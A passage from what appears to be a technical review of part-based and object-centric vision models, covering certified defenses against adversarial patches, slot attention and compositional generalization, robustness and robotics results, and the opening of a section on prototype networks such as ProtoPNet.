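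These results are also easier to overturn than they appear from the vehicle figures. Cosgrove and colleagues tried only two attacks, both black-box, although the network is differentiable. An attacker who knew the occluder model could look for a patch that it wouldn't flag. The adversarially trained network was trained against a weaker attack than the ones in the test, which made it easier to beat. Splitting the same total area into eight patches raised the success rate of Texture PatchAttack against the compositional network from 7.8% to 49.2%.

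### Adding up small pieces of a picture

Compositional networks combine local features with a model of their arrangement. BagNets use local features but ignore their arrangement, so researchers can use them to check how much protection comes from locality alone. Brendel and Bethge built BagNets to make a network's decisions easier to explain (*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, 2019).

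A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which many filters cover a single position instead of a three-by-three square. Each of its final features therefore depends on only a small square of the picture, called the feature's receptive field, which is 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side. The BagNet scores every square for every class, then averages each class's scores across the squares.

BagNets aren't part-based, because they have no stage that identifies an image patch as a wheel or a wing. They also don't check whether the pieces fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

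Even so, the network's five best guesses included the correct ImageNet label 87.6% of the time with 33-pixel squares and 80.5% of the time with 17-pixel squares. The 17-pixel result is about as good as that of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012.

The averaging lets us calculate exactly how much each square contributed to an answer. Brendel and Bethge found that a BagNet often identified a tench, a kind of fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. In another picture, lettering made the network mistake a miniskirt for a book jacket. Maps of these contributions make the network's answers easier to understand without using part-based representations. They show where the evidence is, but not why the deep network gave a particular square a high score.

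### How many features a patch can reach

A small receptive field limits how many features a patch can affect. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) uses this limit to build a provable defense.

They first examined why patches fool ordinary networks so easily. ResNet-50's receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a standard 224-pixel picture, so even a small patch can affect most features. The patch also creates extremely high scores for a wrong class, which dominate the average. On ImageNet, a patch covering 3% of the picture raised the share of local features favoring a wrong class from 59.9% to 84.4%, but it made the final answer wrong 99.9% of the time.

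The limit for a BagNet follows from counting along one side of the picture. Suppose the final features form a grid, and cell $i$ depends on pixels $si$ to $si + r - 1$. Here $r$ is the width of the receptive field, and $s$ is the stride, the distance between neighboring receptive fields. A patch of width $p$ that starts at pixel $a$ overlaps this range only if

$$a - r + 1 \le si \le a + p - 1.$$

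There are $p + r - 1$ whole numbers between these limits, and the possible values of $si$ are $s$ apart. The patch can therefore reach at most

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

cells along each side, where the brackets mean rounding up.

A 32-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224-pixel picture. For a BagNet with 17-pixel squares and a stride of 8, the formula gives $(32 + 17 - 1)/8 = 6$ cells per side, so the patch can affect at most 36 of the 676 cells in the 26-by-26 grid, or about 5%. With 33-pixel squares, it could affect up to 64 cells. For ResNet-50, which has a stride of 32, the formula gives 17 cells per side, but the grid has only seven per side, so the patch can affect every cell.

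### From a limit to a guarantee

Suppose each of the 676 cells casts one vote, and 350 vote for "bird" and 250 for "cat". An attacker who controls 36 cells can at worst turn 36 "bird" votes into "cat" votes, which leaves "bird" ahead by 314 to 286. Each corrupted vote changes the lead by at most two, so any lead of more than 72 is safe, whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is.

This rule is stricter than necessary because it doesn't account for the corrupted cells being next to each other. Xiang and colleagues give an example with eleven cells in a row, in which every third vote is wrong, leaving eight correct votes and three wrong ones. An attacker controls three neighboring cells. Under the rule, the attacker could overturn a lead of six, and the lead here is only five. But any three neighboring cells already include one wrong vote, so the attacker can change only two correct votes,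 and the correct class still wins by six to five.

A BagNet adds scores with no upper limit, so a single corrupted cell could outweigh hundreds of others. PatchGuard prevents this by setting negative scores to zero and then, for each class, deleting the 6-by-6 window with the highest total before adding up the rest. Suppose the attacker wants the answer "cat". Let $t$ be the evidence for "cat" outside the attacked window, $e$ the evidence the attacker creates inside it, and $e'$ the evidence in the window that PatchGuard deletes. PatchGuard deletes the strongest window, so $e' \ge e$, and the final score for "cat" is

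$$t + e - e' \le t.$$

However strong the patch is, it can't raise the score for "cat" above $t$. The correct class, "bird", loses the most if the attacker erases all its evidence inside the patch and PatchGuard then deletes the strongest window of what remains. If "bird" would still beat every other class in this worst case, for every possible position of the attacked window, no patch of that size can change the answer.

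Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that pass this check. Unlike the robust accuracy of ROCK or a capsule network, it can't fall if someone invents a better attack of the same kind.

The guarantee applies only to attacks that leave the cells outside the window unchanged. An attack with an epsilon of 1/255 can slightly change every pixel and therefore affect all 676 cells. If every vote may be corrupted, no lead is large enough to guarantee the result, so the proof leaves open whether a BagNet would resist such an attack. The guarantee also doesn't cover two patches that are far apart, unless the defender deletes a window large enough to cover both.

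PatchGuard's protection lowers accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the picture, it had 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy. ResNet-50 has 76.1% clean accuracy, and a BagNet without the defense has 56.5%, so nearly all the loss in clean accuracy comes from restricting the network to small squares. The loss was much smaller with only ten ImageNet classes. Clean accuracy fell from 99.6% for ResNet-50 to 95.0% for PatchGuard, whose certified accuracy was 86.7%.

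The local pieces don't have to resemble parts either. Xiang and colleagues also applied PatchGuard to a network that classifies narrow strips running from one edge of a picture to the other, then combines the results. These strips aren't natural parts of anything, yet on CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture, this version certified 57.7% of pictures, compared with 47.3% for the BagNet version. On ImageNet, the BagNet version did better.

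### Guarantees for ordinary networks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) removed the need for small receptive fields. It covers regions of the picture itself, so it can use any classifier.

PatchCleanser uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The standard set has 36 masks. For a 32-pixel patch, each mask is 64 pixels wide, because it has to cover the patch even when the patch falls between two mask positions. The procedure has up to three steps:

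1. The classifier labels the picture once under each mask. If all the answers agree, PatchCleanser returns that answer.
2. Otherwise, it examines each mask that produced a minority answer. It keeps that mask in place, adds every possible second mask, and returns the minority answer if all the new answers agree with one another.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

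If the classifier labels the unattacked picture correctly under every pair of masks, PatchCleanser must also label the attacked picture correctly. At least one first mask hides the patch and produces the correct answer, so the answers in step 1 can't all agree on a wrong label. A wrong minority answer can only come from a mask that leaves some of the patch visible. One of the second masks then hides the patch and produces the correct answer, so the wrong answer fails step 2. If the correct answer is in the minority, the first mask that hides the patch passes step 2, because the patch stays hidden and every second mask also produces the correct answer.

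The table compares the results on ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the picture. ViT is a standard vision transformer.

| Network and defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet with PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| ResNet with PatchCleanser | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| ViT with PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |

The same ViT has 84.8% clean accuracy without any defense, so PatchCleanser lowers it by less than one point. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is also higher than PatchGuard's clean accuracy. Its main drawback is that it takes about 0.67 seconds per picture, compared with 0.04 for PatchGuard. A faster version took 0.08 seconds and still certified 44.3% of pictures.

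PatchCleanser requires the defender to estimate the maximum size of the patch in advance. Its certified accuracy was 45.8% on a sample of 500 pictures against two separate patches, each covering 1% of the picture, compared with 63.2% against a single patch covering 2%. Like PatchGuard's, its guarantee doesn't cover changes spread over the whole picture, because no mask could hide them without hiding the object too.

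PatchCleanser's certificate depends on whether a classifier still recognizes an object with two regions hidden, which is a test of resistance to occlusion. Compositional networks were designed to handle occlusion, so they might work well as its classifier. But the ViT's results show that a network can do well on this test without part-based representations.

### Certified defenses in 2025 and 2026

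Recent work has mostly continued with masking. *PatchCURE* (2023) extended PatchCleanser so that it can mask a network's internal features as well as the picture. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) adapts PatchCleanser to pictures with several correct labels, and still describes the original as the state of the art for pictures with one label. *CertMask* (2025), another masking defense, also compares its results with PatchCleanser's as the state of the art. *MRCert* (2026) builds on a ViT and uses PatchCURE as its main masking baseline.

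Training can matter more than the choice of network. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to the same collection of German traffic signs that Cosgrove and colleagues used. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified a ResNet-50 on only 4.8% of pictures, because the network misclassified partly masked signs. Training the network to handle masked pictures raised this to 60.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 2.4 percentage points. The experiment used 2,000 test pictures and trained each network only once.

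The compositional network kept 34.6% accuracy on these signs when Sparse-RS placed a patch covering 1% of the image. The retrained ResNet-50 is guaranteed to keep 60.0% against any single square patch covering 2.4%. The gap is only approximate because the two studies used different networks and test images, but the conventional network faced the harder test, since its patch was larger and the attacker could choose it without restriction.

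## Slot models on new combinations of objects and properties

Researchers have tested most part-based designs for robustness, but they developed slot models mainly for systematic generalization. A slot model divides a scene among a small set of vectors called slots, ideally with one object in each. If it stores a ball and a cube separately, it may be able to handle a scene that combines them in a new way.

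Slots usually hold whole objects, so their successes are better evidence about composition than about parts. A slot also doesn't have to represent an object's shape and color separately, which matters because the most thorough test of slot models uses new combinations of properties.

### How slots compete for a picture

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method that most later slot models use. A conventional network first turns the picture into feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, each describing a small region. Slot attention then sorts these regions into $K$ slots.

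The slots start as random vectors, all drawn from one bell-shaped distribution whose center and spread the network has learned. The network compares every region with every slot and gives slot $j$ a share of region $i$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}.$$

Here $s_j$ is the slot, $k$ and $q$ are learned transformations, and $D$ is the length of the vectors they produce. Each slot then collects a weighted mean of its regions,

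$$u_j = \frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\,v(x_i)}{\sum_i a_{ij}},$$

where $v$ is another learned transformation. A small network, the same one for every slot, uses $u_j$ to update the slot. The whole procedure runs three times.

The sum in the first formula runs over the slots, so the slots' shares of each region add up to 1. The slots therefore compete, because one can gain a larger share of a region only if the others lose some of theirs. Most attention mechanisms normalize over the regions instead, which would let two slots describe the same ball while no slot described the cube.

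A made-up example shows how a slight difference between slots can grow into a division of the scene. A picture has two regions on a ball, both with features $(2, 0)$, and two on a cube, both with features $(0, 2)$. Slot A starts at $(0.6, 0.4)$ and slot B at $(0.4, 0.6)$. Without the learned transformations and the scaling, A's score for a ball region is 1.2 and B's is 0.8, so A gets 60% of the ball. A's weighted mean is then about $(1.2, 0.8)$, which is closer to the ball's features than A was before. If the mean simply replaces the old slot, A's share of the ball rises to 69% in the next round and 82% in the one after, and B's share of the cube rises by the same amounts.

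A decoder produces a picture $\hat{x}_j$ from each slot separately, along with a mask $m_j$ that sets how much the slot contributes to each pixel. The masks add up to 1 at every pixel, and the reconstruction is $\sum_j m_j \hat{x}_j$. Training reduces the difference between this reconstruction and the original picture, so nobody has to label the objects.

The procedure resembles routing by agreement in capsule networks, except that all slots use the same transformations and any slot can hold any object. This avoids the problem Hinton saw in reserving each capsule for one type of thing. It also lets a user change the number of slots after training.

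Locatello and colleagues trained a slot attention model with seven slots on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple solids, using scenes of up to six objects. Its masks scored 98.8% on the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well a grouping of pixels matches the true objects (0% is chance and 100% is perfect). A version with ordinary layers in place of slot attention scored 60.4%. When the number of slots was raised to 11 after training, the model still separated the objects well in scenes of up to ten.

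The masks also show which region each slot describes. Locatello and colleagues suggest using them to find errors, but say more work is needed to establish how well the masks explain a network's predictions.

The number of slots partly determines what a model treats as one object. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) describes how a model may fail by splitting objects into pieces or merging several into one. It also notes that the right division depends on the task, since a tree could be one object or a collection of branches and leaves. A slot can therefore end up holding a part, but the models aren't trained to find parts or to record which object each part belongs to.

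### Three worlds with missing combinations

Adding more objects to a scene is a fairly mild test. In *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) tested slot models on new combinations of properties. The slot models did better than earlier models that try to give each property its own number, which had generalized very poorly to such combinations. But Montero and colleagues also found that an important limitation remained. The pictures were simple, and the new combinations affected a single object.

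In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, using three synthetic worlds where they could control every property of every object.

| World | Properties of an object | Possible objects | Share in training: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 8 shapes, 3 sizes, 8 materials | 192 | 80%, 40%, 20% |
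| Super-CLEVR | 21 kinds of vehicle, 2 sizes, 2 materials, 8 colors, 4 textures | 2,688 | 10%, 5%, 1% |
| MOVi-C | 36 everyday things, 3 sizes | 108 | 80%, 40%, 20% |

In each world, 20% of the possible objects appear only in the final test. For example, a model might train on small rusty teapots and large rusty cones, then have to answer questions about a large rusty teapot. Every training set has 40,000 pictures with three to six objects each, so the hard sets have less variety but just as many pictures. The Super-CLEVR training sets use much smaller shares of the possible objects because models trained on 20% of them did no worse on new combinations than on familiar ones.

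The comparison starts from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled photographs. It represents a picture as 256 vectors. The slot version, DINOSAURv2, adds slot attention to DINOv2 and learns to reconstruct DINOv2's features instead of pixels. It represents the picture as seven slots, enough for six objects and the background. A second transformer takes a question and either the 256 vectors or the seven slots, and picks an answer. Kapl and colleagues trained a two-layer and a five-layer version of this second transformer.

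The table shows accuracy on the new combinations. The slot columns give the difference from DINOv2 in percentage points.

| World and training set | Small model: DINOv2 | Small model: slots | Larger model: DINOv2 | Larger model: slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5% | +7.0 | 85.4% | −2.9 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 58.8% | +12.3 | 70.3% | +3.0 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0% | +5.6 | 55.4% | +0.1 |
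| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9% | −0.3 | 68.1% | −3.5 |
| Super-CLEVR, medium | 57.0% | +1.6 | 63.0% | −2.2 |
| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7% | +1.2 | 51.7% | +0.4 |
| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5% | +1.0 | 60.0% | −0.8 |
| MOVi-C, medium | 53.6% | +1.1 | 56.0% | −0.4 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4% | +1.6 | 54.0% | 0.0 |

A model given only the questions scored between 41% and 49%, so the scores near 50% on the hard sets are not far above what a model can get by guessing from the wording without seeing the picture.

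Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots generalize better when the variety of training objects, the number of pictures or the computing power for answering questions is limited. Their results support this for the small model, but the large gains all come from CLEVRTex. With the larger model, slots had no notable advantage on any hard set. Small leads are also uncertain, because the paper reports accuracy without the spread over repeated runs.

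A second pair of encoders gave similar results. Adding slots to SigLIP2, which learned from images paired with text, helped the small question-answering model in all nine cases, by up to 9.7 points. With the larger model, the effect of adding slots ranged from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 0.9, with a loss of 0.8 on the hard set of Super-CLEVR.

The drop in accuracy from familiar to new combinations is a fairer measure of systematic generalization. On the medium set of CLEVRTex, this drop was smaller for slots than for DINOv2, whichever model answered the questions. With the small model, accuracy fell by 11.7 points for slots and 17.8 for DINOv2. With the larger model, it fell by 16.6 and 23.1 points. On the hard set, the difference shrank to about 3 points. In the other two worlds, the drops were within about two points of each other and were sometimes larger for slots.

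### Is it only compression?

A small transformer can work with seven vectors more easily than with 256, so slots might help simply because they are few. Any good summary of the picture would then help as much. Kapl and colleagues tested this by shrinking DINOv2's output in two other ways. They used k-means, which groups similar vectors and keeps the average of each group, and a cross-attention layer, which learns to extract a fixed number of vectors while the question-answering model trains. They also used cross-attention to expand the seven slots to 256 vectors.

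The table shows the differences from DINOv2 on new combinations in CLEVRTex, for the easy, medium and hard sets in that order.

| Representation | Vectors | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 7 | −16.5, −9.1, −3.1 | −32.6, −21.3, −9.1 |
| k-means | 128 | −1.1, +1.2, −0.6 | −4.7, −4.3, −1.3 |
| Cross-attention | 7 | −1.2, −4.8, −2.3 | −6.5, −2.4, −1.7 |
| Slots | 7 | +7.0, +12.3, +5.6 | −2.9, +3.0, +0.1 |
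| Slots, expanded | 256 | +0.1, +9.8, +1.0 | −5.9, −0.3, −1.4 |

Compression alone doesn't produce the gain. Both other seven-vector summaries did worse than the full DINOv2 output, and they did worse than slots in every column.

Part of DINOSAURv2's advantage over the controls could come from extra training. It had trained on unlabeled pictures from the same synthetic world before it was trained on any questions, whereas the k-means procedure involves no training and the cross-attention layer learned only from the questions and answers. The best check would be to repeat the reconstruction training with a different bottleneck in place of slot attention. Kapl and colleagues tried this with cross-attention and say it worked less well, but they give no figures and think it may have needed more tuning.

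With the larger question-answering model, increasing the number of slots from seven to 11 also raised accuracy in CLEVRTex, to 85.7%, 74.3% and 56.8% on the three sets, slightly above DINOv2 even on the easy one. Seven slots leave none spare in a scene with six objects and a background. DINOv2 didn't benefit from a larger question-answering model in the same way, and its accuracy stayed level or fell with ten or 15 layers instead of five.

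Slots also reduce the computation needed to train the question-answering model. Each training step takes about four times as much computation with DINOv2's vectors. On the easy set of Super-CLEVR, DINOv2 needed 1.5 times the total computation to match the best slot result, and scored 3.5 points higher after using three times as much. These figures cover only the question-answering model. DINOSAURv2 also has to run DINOv2 first, and training its slots took 300,000 steps.

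The variety of the training pictures mattered more than their number or the use of slots. Nearly all models did at least as well with about 16,000 pictures from the easy set as with all 40,000 from the medium set.

### Perfect information and wrong answers

To find out how much of the difficulty lies in seeing the objects, Kapl and colleagues trained an oracle, a question-answering model that gets a list of the true properties of every visible object instead of a picture. The larger version answered at least 95.8% of questions correctly on familiar combinations. The table shows its accuracy on new ones.

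| World | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 99.2% | 97.5% | 76.2% |
| Super-CLEVR | 93.3% | 91.6% | 67.0% |
| MOVi-C | 96.3% | 84.2% | 78.8% |

The oracle is given everything that a slot model is supposed to provide, and its input also separates the properties of each object. It still got about a quarter of the CLEVRTex questions wrong after training on the hard set. Because its input was correct, those errors must come from how the model learned to use that information, not from vision.

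A likely reason is that training on few combinations lets models rely on shortcuts. The hard set of CLEVRTex contains about 38 objects, so each shape appears in fewer than five of its 24 possible combinations of size and material. If all the medium-sized teapots in training happen to be rusty, a model can use "teapot" and "medium" as evidence of rust, because nothing in the training set forces it to rely only on the entry for material. This shortcut works on familiar objects but fails on a medium-sized denim teapot.

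This limits what designers can expect from slots or parts. Slot attention supplies only candidates for the reusable elements of a compositional representation, and the network that reads the slots has to learn from examples how to combine them. Better vision would still help a great deal. On the same hard set, slots and DINOv2 both scored about 55%, roughly 21 points below the oracle.

### When slots are guaranteed to generalize

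In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) proved that a slot model will handle new combinations if its decoder has a suitable structure and its encoder and decoder are consistent with each other. Experiments with synthetic images supported the result.

A simple case shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a decoder draws each slot separately and adds up the drawings, so that a scene with contents $z_1$ and $z_2$ becomes

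$$\hat{x} = f(z_1) + f(z_2).$$

If the decoder has learned to draw a ball and a cube in separate scenes, it can draw them together, because neither object's term depends on the other's slot. A decoder that processed both slots jointly could produce any output for a pair that was not in its training data.

The encoder, which turns a picture into slots, has no such protection. It might produce nonsense when it first meets a ball beside a cube. Training can prevent this by taking the ball's slot from one picture and the cube's slot from another, drawing the mixed scene, and requiring the encoder $g$ to recover the slots:

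$$g\big(f(z_1) + f(z_2)\big) = (z_1, z_2).$$

The model thus practices on combinations that its training pictures lack.

The original slot attention model meets neither condition exactly. Its masks compete at every pixel, so each slot's contribution to the image depends on the other slots, and its training doesn't require the encoder to recover mixed slots. This kind of proof therefore doesn't apply to it, though it may still generalize in practice.

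The simple case also doesn't cover new combinations of properties within a slot. The decoder must be able to draw each object before it can combine them. If all the cubes in training were red, a slot for a blue cube is new, and adding up separate drawings doesn't help. Kapl and colleagues posed this problem, and separating objects solves only part of it.

### Altered objects and corrupted scenes

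If slots keep objects apart, an unfamiliar object should affect only its own slot. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, tested this with four object-centric models, including slot attention, on five datasets of synthetic images. They trained 200 models, using ten random seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. They then trained a small network to predict each object's properties from the models' vectors.

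At test time, they gave one object per scene a new color, a new shape, or a surface in the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. The small network predicted the properties of the unaltered objects about as well as before, but its predictions for the altered object were often much worse. Retraining the small network on altered scenes helped little, so the vector itself had lost information.

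This is good evidence that the models keep errors on one object from spreading to others, but weaker evidence that slots are better than the alternatives. Dittadi and colleagues also trained 50 conventional autoencoders, which encode the whole scene in one vector, and saw a similar trend. But those networks often did so poorly on ordinary scenes that their performance had little room to drop.

Changes to the whole scene had less predictable effects. Covering part of the picture with a gray square or adding more objects hardly affected how well the models separated the objects, but cropping and enlarging the picture often made them much worse at it. In all these cases, the small network became less accurate at reading the objects' properties.

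In *RobustCLEVR*, Drenkow and Unberath (2023) tested how corruptions such as blur, clouds and poor exposure affect six object-centric models trained on clean CLEVR pictures. Slot attention wasn't among them. They scored each model by the average overlap between the regions it found and the true objects. SPAIR, the best model on clean pictures, scored 73% on them. Noise and ordinary blur hardly affected it (72% and 71%), but its score fell to 58% with clouds, 47% with motion blur and 25% when the brightness curve changed.

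Drenkow and Unberath blame the training method. A model that learns by reconstructing pictures has to store brightness and other details that are irrelevant to where the objects are, so changing those details can disrupt how the model divides the picture into objects. Newer models such as DINOSAURv2 reconstruct DINOv2's features instead, which may reduce the problem.

They also conclude that these models are no more robust by nature than other networks. The experiments can't settle this, because they include no other kind of network. They also report that adding a few corrupted pictures to the training set often made models less robust, but this is doubtful too. After such training, the overlap score on clean pictures fell from 65% to 29% for one model, IODINE, and rose from 12% to 73% for another, SPACE. Changes this large seem more likely to come from training runs succeeding or failing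 than from a few corrupted pictures.

None of this involves an attacker. Drenkow and Unberath deliberately left out adversarial changes, and there appears to be no published evaluation of slot models under AutoAttack or a comparable white-box attack. Such a test would be feasible because slot attention is differentiable. The starting slots are random, so the attack should average the gradient over several draws. It should also target the shares $a_{ij}$ directly, much as the vote attack did with capsule networks. A slot model built on DINOv2 would probably be fragile without adversarial training, because its slots are computed from DINOv2's features and an attack that changes the features can change the slots.

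### Planning with slots

Studies from 2026 test slots in systems that choose actions. A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, so a planner can compare many action sequences and pick the one predicted to end closest to the goal. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) compared three world models on PushT, a task in which a disk must push a T-shaped block into position. One predicts slots, one predicts the full grid of DINOv2 features, and one (LeWM) predicts a single vector for the whole scene and learns everything from scratch.

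When the colors of the objects changed in PushT, the slot model kept the highest success rate, the DINOv2 model's rate fell moderately, and LeWM's collapsed. In a second task, where a robot arm moves a cube, the slot and DINOv2 models were about equally robust. Nazirjonov and colleagues therefore attribute most of the robustness to the pretrained features that both models use. The slot model's remaining lead on PushT may also come from its features rather than its slots, because it used DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2.

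All three models failed when the objects changed shape, for instance from a T to an L. A different shape moves differently when the disk pushes it, so recognizing the object isn't enough. A model with explicit parts might do better here, since a T and an L both consist of two bars, but a slot that holds the whole block doesn't separate the bars.

Planning was more successful when the slots separated objects better. Nazirjonov and colleagues saved the slot encoder at several stages of its training and built a world model from each. On PushT, the correlation between planning success and slot quality was 0.96 by one measure and 0.94 by another. Planning success leveled off once the slots were good. The correlation doesn't prove that better separation was the cause, because an encoder that has trained for longer may also have improved in other ways.

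They also compared two finished encoders. The success rate was 84.7% with the encoder that had clean slots and 74.7% with the one that had muddled slots. The rate with muddled slots rose to 85.3% when the model also received the position of the disk and was trained to predict hidden slots from visible ones.

### Robots and clutter

*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, because its slot model uses the same DINOv2 network that it is compared with. Both provide the visual input for a robot arm that learns from demonstrations, DINOv2 with 196 vectors and the slot model with ten. The table shows how often the robot succeeded after the scene changed.

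| Change | DINOv2 | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new textures | 27% | 48% |
| Simulation, new lighting | 52% | 71% |
| Simulation, extra objects | 39% | 21% |
| Real robot, new textures | 8% | 29% |
| Real robot, extra objects | 6% | 27% |

Slots improved results by about 20 points in four of the five cases. The real-robot figures come from 12 trials on each of four tasks, so 27% means about 13 successes out of 48, but the gap is still too large to attribute to chance in the trials. As in the question-answering experiments, the slot layer had extra training, here on a standard collection of photographs, so the slot structure may not account for all of the improvement.

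The exception is revealing because extra objects are the kind of change slots should handle best. Chapin and colleagues looked at the masks and found that slots were merging objects. When a scene has more objects than slots, an irrelevant object ends up in the same slot as the gripper or the target, and the robot gets a mixture of the two.

More slots reduced this problem but created another. Chapin and colleagues varied the number of slots in a version of the model trained on videos of robots, and retrained the robot's controller each time. In simulated scenes with extra objects, the controller succeeded 34% of the time with four slots, 46% with ten and 60% with 20. In ordinary scenes, however, its success rate fell from 76% with ten slots to about 61% with 20. They suggest that the surplus slots split the relevant objects into parts, which left the controller with more vectors to sort out.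 If they are right, parts made this task harder, but that is only weak evidence against parts in general, because these were accidental fragments with nothing to indicate which ones belonged together.

### The challenge from segmentation models

All the slot models described so far learn to separate objects without labels. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein and colleagues argued that this is no longer necessary because segmentation models now separate objects better than slot models do. A segmentation model can cut out each object in a picture, and an ordinary encoder can then describe each cutout separately. The number of objects doesn't have to be fixed in advance, so objects are less likely to be merged.

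They also argued that finding objects was never the real goal, and that how well a model's masks match the true objects, the measure researchers mostly use to rank slot models, is a poor guide to whether the slots are useful for generalization or reasoning. The evidence is mixed. Dittadi and colleagues found that models with better masks also gave better information about the objects' properties, and the planning results also favor better masks, up to a certain quality.

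Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, responded to the criticism by measuring usefulness directly. They connected slot models to a language model and asked it questions about photographs. On GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations, DINOv2's 196 vectors gave 61.8% accuracy with the larger of two language models. Seven slots computed from DINOv2 gave 56.3%, and the team's own improved slot model gave 58.3%. A version given random noise instead of a picture scored 40.3%.

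Singh and colleagues call the slots competitive given how few there are. The difference was under a point on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, but slots lost several points on questions that need more detail. These photographs didn't test new combinations, so the results don't contradict those from CLEVRTex. They suggest, however, that seven slots leave out much of what matters in a real scene.

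Whether segmentation models are the better choice probably depends on the task. Chapin and colleagues also tried one, combining it with DINOv2 to describe up to ten objects, but the robot failed to learn usable behavior. This wasn't a fair test of segmentation, because they withheld each object's position, which a robot arm needs. The system was also slow, and its masks flickered from one video frame to the next. Slots avoided both problems because they come from a lightweight layer on top of the encoder and carry over between frames.

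## Prototype networks and what their explanations show

Prototype networks are designed primarily to be easy to understand. For most of the networks described so far, this was a side benefit that researchers illustrated with a few example pictures. A prototype network explains an answer by showing pairs of image patches, to indicate that this part of the new picture looks like that part of a training picture. Birdwatchers and radiologists often justify their judgments the same way. If such an explanation works, it should help a person see why the network gave an answer and notice when the answer is wrong.

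### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That* (2018), and most later prototype networks are modelled on it. They trained it mainly on CUB-200, a standard set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. It learned from the species labels alone, without part labels.

A conventional network, minus its final classification layer, first turns a photograph into a feature map, which is a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. ProtoPNet also stores ten vectors for each species, or 2,000 in total. These are the prototypes. It compares each prototype $p_j$ with every vector $z$ in the grid and keeps the best match:

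$$s_j = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + \eta}.$$

The score rises as the distance between the two vectors shrinks, and the small constant $\eta$ keeps it finite when they are identical. The score of species $k$ is a weighted sum of these scores, $S_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,s_j$, and the network predicts the species with the highest score.

The table gives a made-up example with two prototypes for each of two species and $\eta$ at 0.0001.

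| Prototype | Squared distance to the closest vector in the new picture | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker head | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Woodpecker wing | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| Sparrow head | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Sparrow wing | 0.10 | 2.4 |

If each prototype counts only toward its own species, with a weight of 1, "woodpecker" scores 7.6 and "sparrow" 3.5. The user sees the new bird's head beside a woodpecker's head from a training image, with a score of 4.6, and a similar pair for the wing.

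In the first of three training stages, the network learns its features and prototypes together. The loss penalizes wrong answers, pulls at least one patch of every picture toward a prototype of the correct species, and pushes all of that picture's patches away from the prototypes of other species.

The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector of a patch from a training picture of the same species. The prototype can then be displayed as that patch. Chen and colleagues proved that if projection moves the prototypes only a little, it can't overturn a correct answer that has a large enough lead.

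The third stage pushes negative weights toward zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it isn't a woodpecker". During the first stage, a prototype has a weight of −0.5 for every species but its own, which would change the scores in the example to 5.9 and −0.3.

Adding these prototypes changes accuracy only slightly. Across six underlying networks, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points lower to 2.9 points higher than that of the same network without prototypes. Three ProtoPNets combined reached 84.8% accuracy on photographs cropped to the bird.

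Training does not require a prototype to match a part that a person would name. In the examples that Chen and colleagues show, most prototypes do match such a part, for instance a head or a yellow wing stripe. Others match the background, and the team could remove many of these automatically. ProtoPNet keeps the best match for each prototype wherever it occurs in the image, without checking how the parts fit together. In this respect it is closer to a BagNet than to a structural description.

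### Trees, transformers and codes without stored vectors

ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. At each branching point, the network checks whether one prototype is present in the picture, and the result determines which prototype it checks next. The absence of a part can therefore also count as evidence. Because the species share prototypes, the tree for CUB-200 has 511 prototypes, one per branching point, instead of 2,000, and the network checks at most ten of them for each picture.

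ProtoViT uses a vision transformer to produce the features. Each prototype combines up to four small patches. The model adds up the patches' cosine similarities, which compare the directions of two vectors and are at most 1, so a perfect match on four patches scores 4.

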